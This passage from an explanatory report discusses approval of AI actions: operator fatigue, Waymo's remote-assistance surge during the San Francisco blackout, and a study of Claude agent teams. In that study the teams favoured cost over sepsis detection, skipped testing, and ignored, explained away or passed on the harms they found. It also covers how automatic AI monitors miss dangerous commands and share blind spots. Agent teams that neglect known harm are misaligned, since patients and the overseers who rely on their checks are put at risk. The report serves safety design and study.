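| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The pattern follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure on people, so the percentages are weak evidence about real operators. Anthropic's testers, however, did get worse as requests accumulated.

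A system can ask less often by asking about a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, although plans probably also give them more to disagree with.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action, and too many of Waymo's robotaxis asked for help at once. The robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Their driving software isn't a language-model agent, but an agent in a plant could depend on operators in the same way.

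Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A queue like this can grow quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If an outage raises requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait five minutes even if each answer takes only seconds.

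Waymo's explanation is plausible, but its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), didn't say how many cars had stopped. It emphasised that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and mentioned delays "in some cases". The later filing reports that 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops, and that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

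The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more serious problems, including that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about what the emergency services experienced, and mentioned only two cars that their staff had moved. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area, so it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals does fit Waymo's data, since 63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593.

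Outsiders can't check how badly Waymo was understaffed that evening. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff the company had relative to its fleet. Waymo (2026) had reported that in February it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often such staff intervene. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

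Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. This makes sense because hundreds of cars had been asking about effects of the same event. But it also means that people check fewer junctions, and police officers were directing traffic at some junctions that evening.

A person can answer the system promptly and still be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and asked remote staff whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, but the car should have kept waiting.

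A plant could face a similar surge in a storm, when several pumping stations fail together and the agents' questions reach operators who are already busy. Engineers could group requests that have a common cause and put the most urgent first. They also need to decide what each process does until someone answers, since waiting isn't always safe. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Pumps and valves that depend on each other could pose the same problem.

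### Approval by other agents

AI agents could review each other's actions without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check worked as well late in a session as at the start. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones.

However, adding agents can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had favoured.

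With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another task.

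The teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they found harmful results less often. When they found harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to others. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders don't help in emergencies. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams, but the link was weaker for the recommender.

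Review by other agents did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either, and a group chat helped only in some cases.

Teams did best when one agent was safety lead, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures in place, the teams matched the single agents on the sepsis task. They came close on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

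These experiments covered only Claude models, in software and consulting tasks. The agents knew both goals from the start, so they weren't missing a decisive fact. The reviewers checked pieces of software rather than approving commands to equipment, so the results don't directly test the official advice. Anthropic's automatic check may have done better because it judges one action at a time and can block it.

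Reviewing agents also need different information from the agent they review. If each reviewer misses 11 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's check did, two reviewers whose errors were independent would both miss only about 1 percent. But two agents that read the same control screen would both approve starting the open pump, because the screen doesn't show the permit. A safety lead at the waterworks would be more useful if it also had to find out what the screen leaves out, for example by messaging the maintenance crew before any pump starts.
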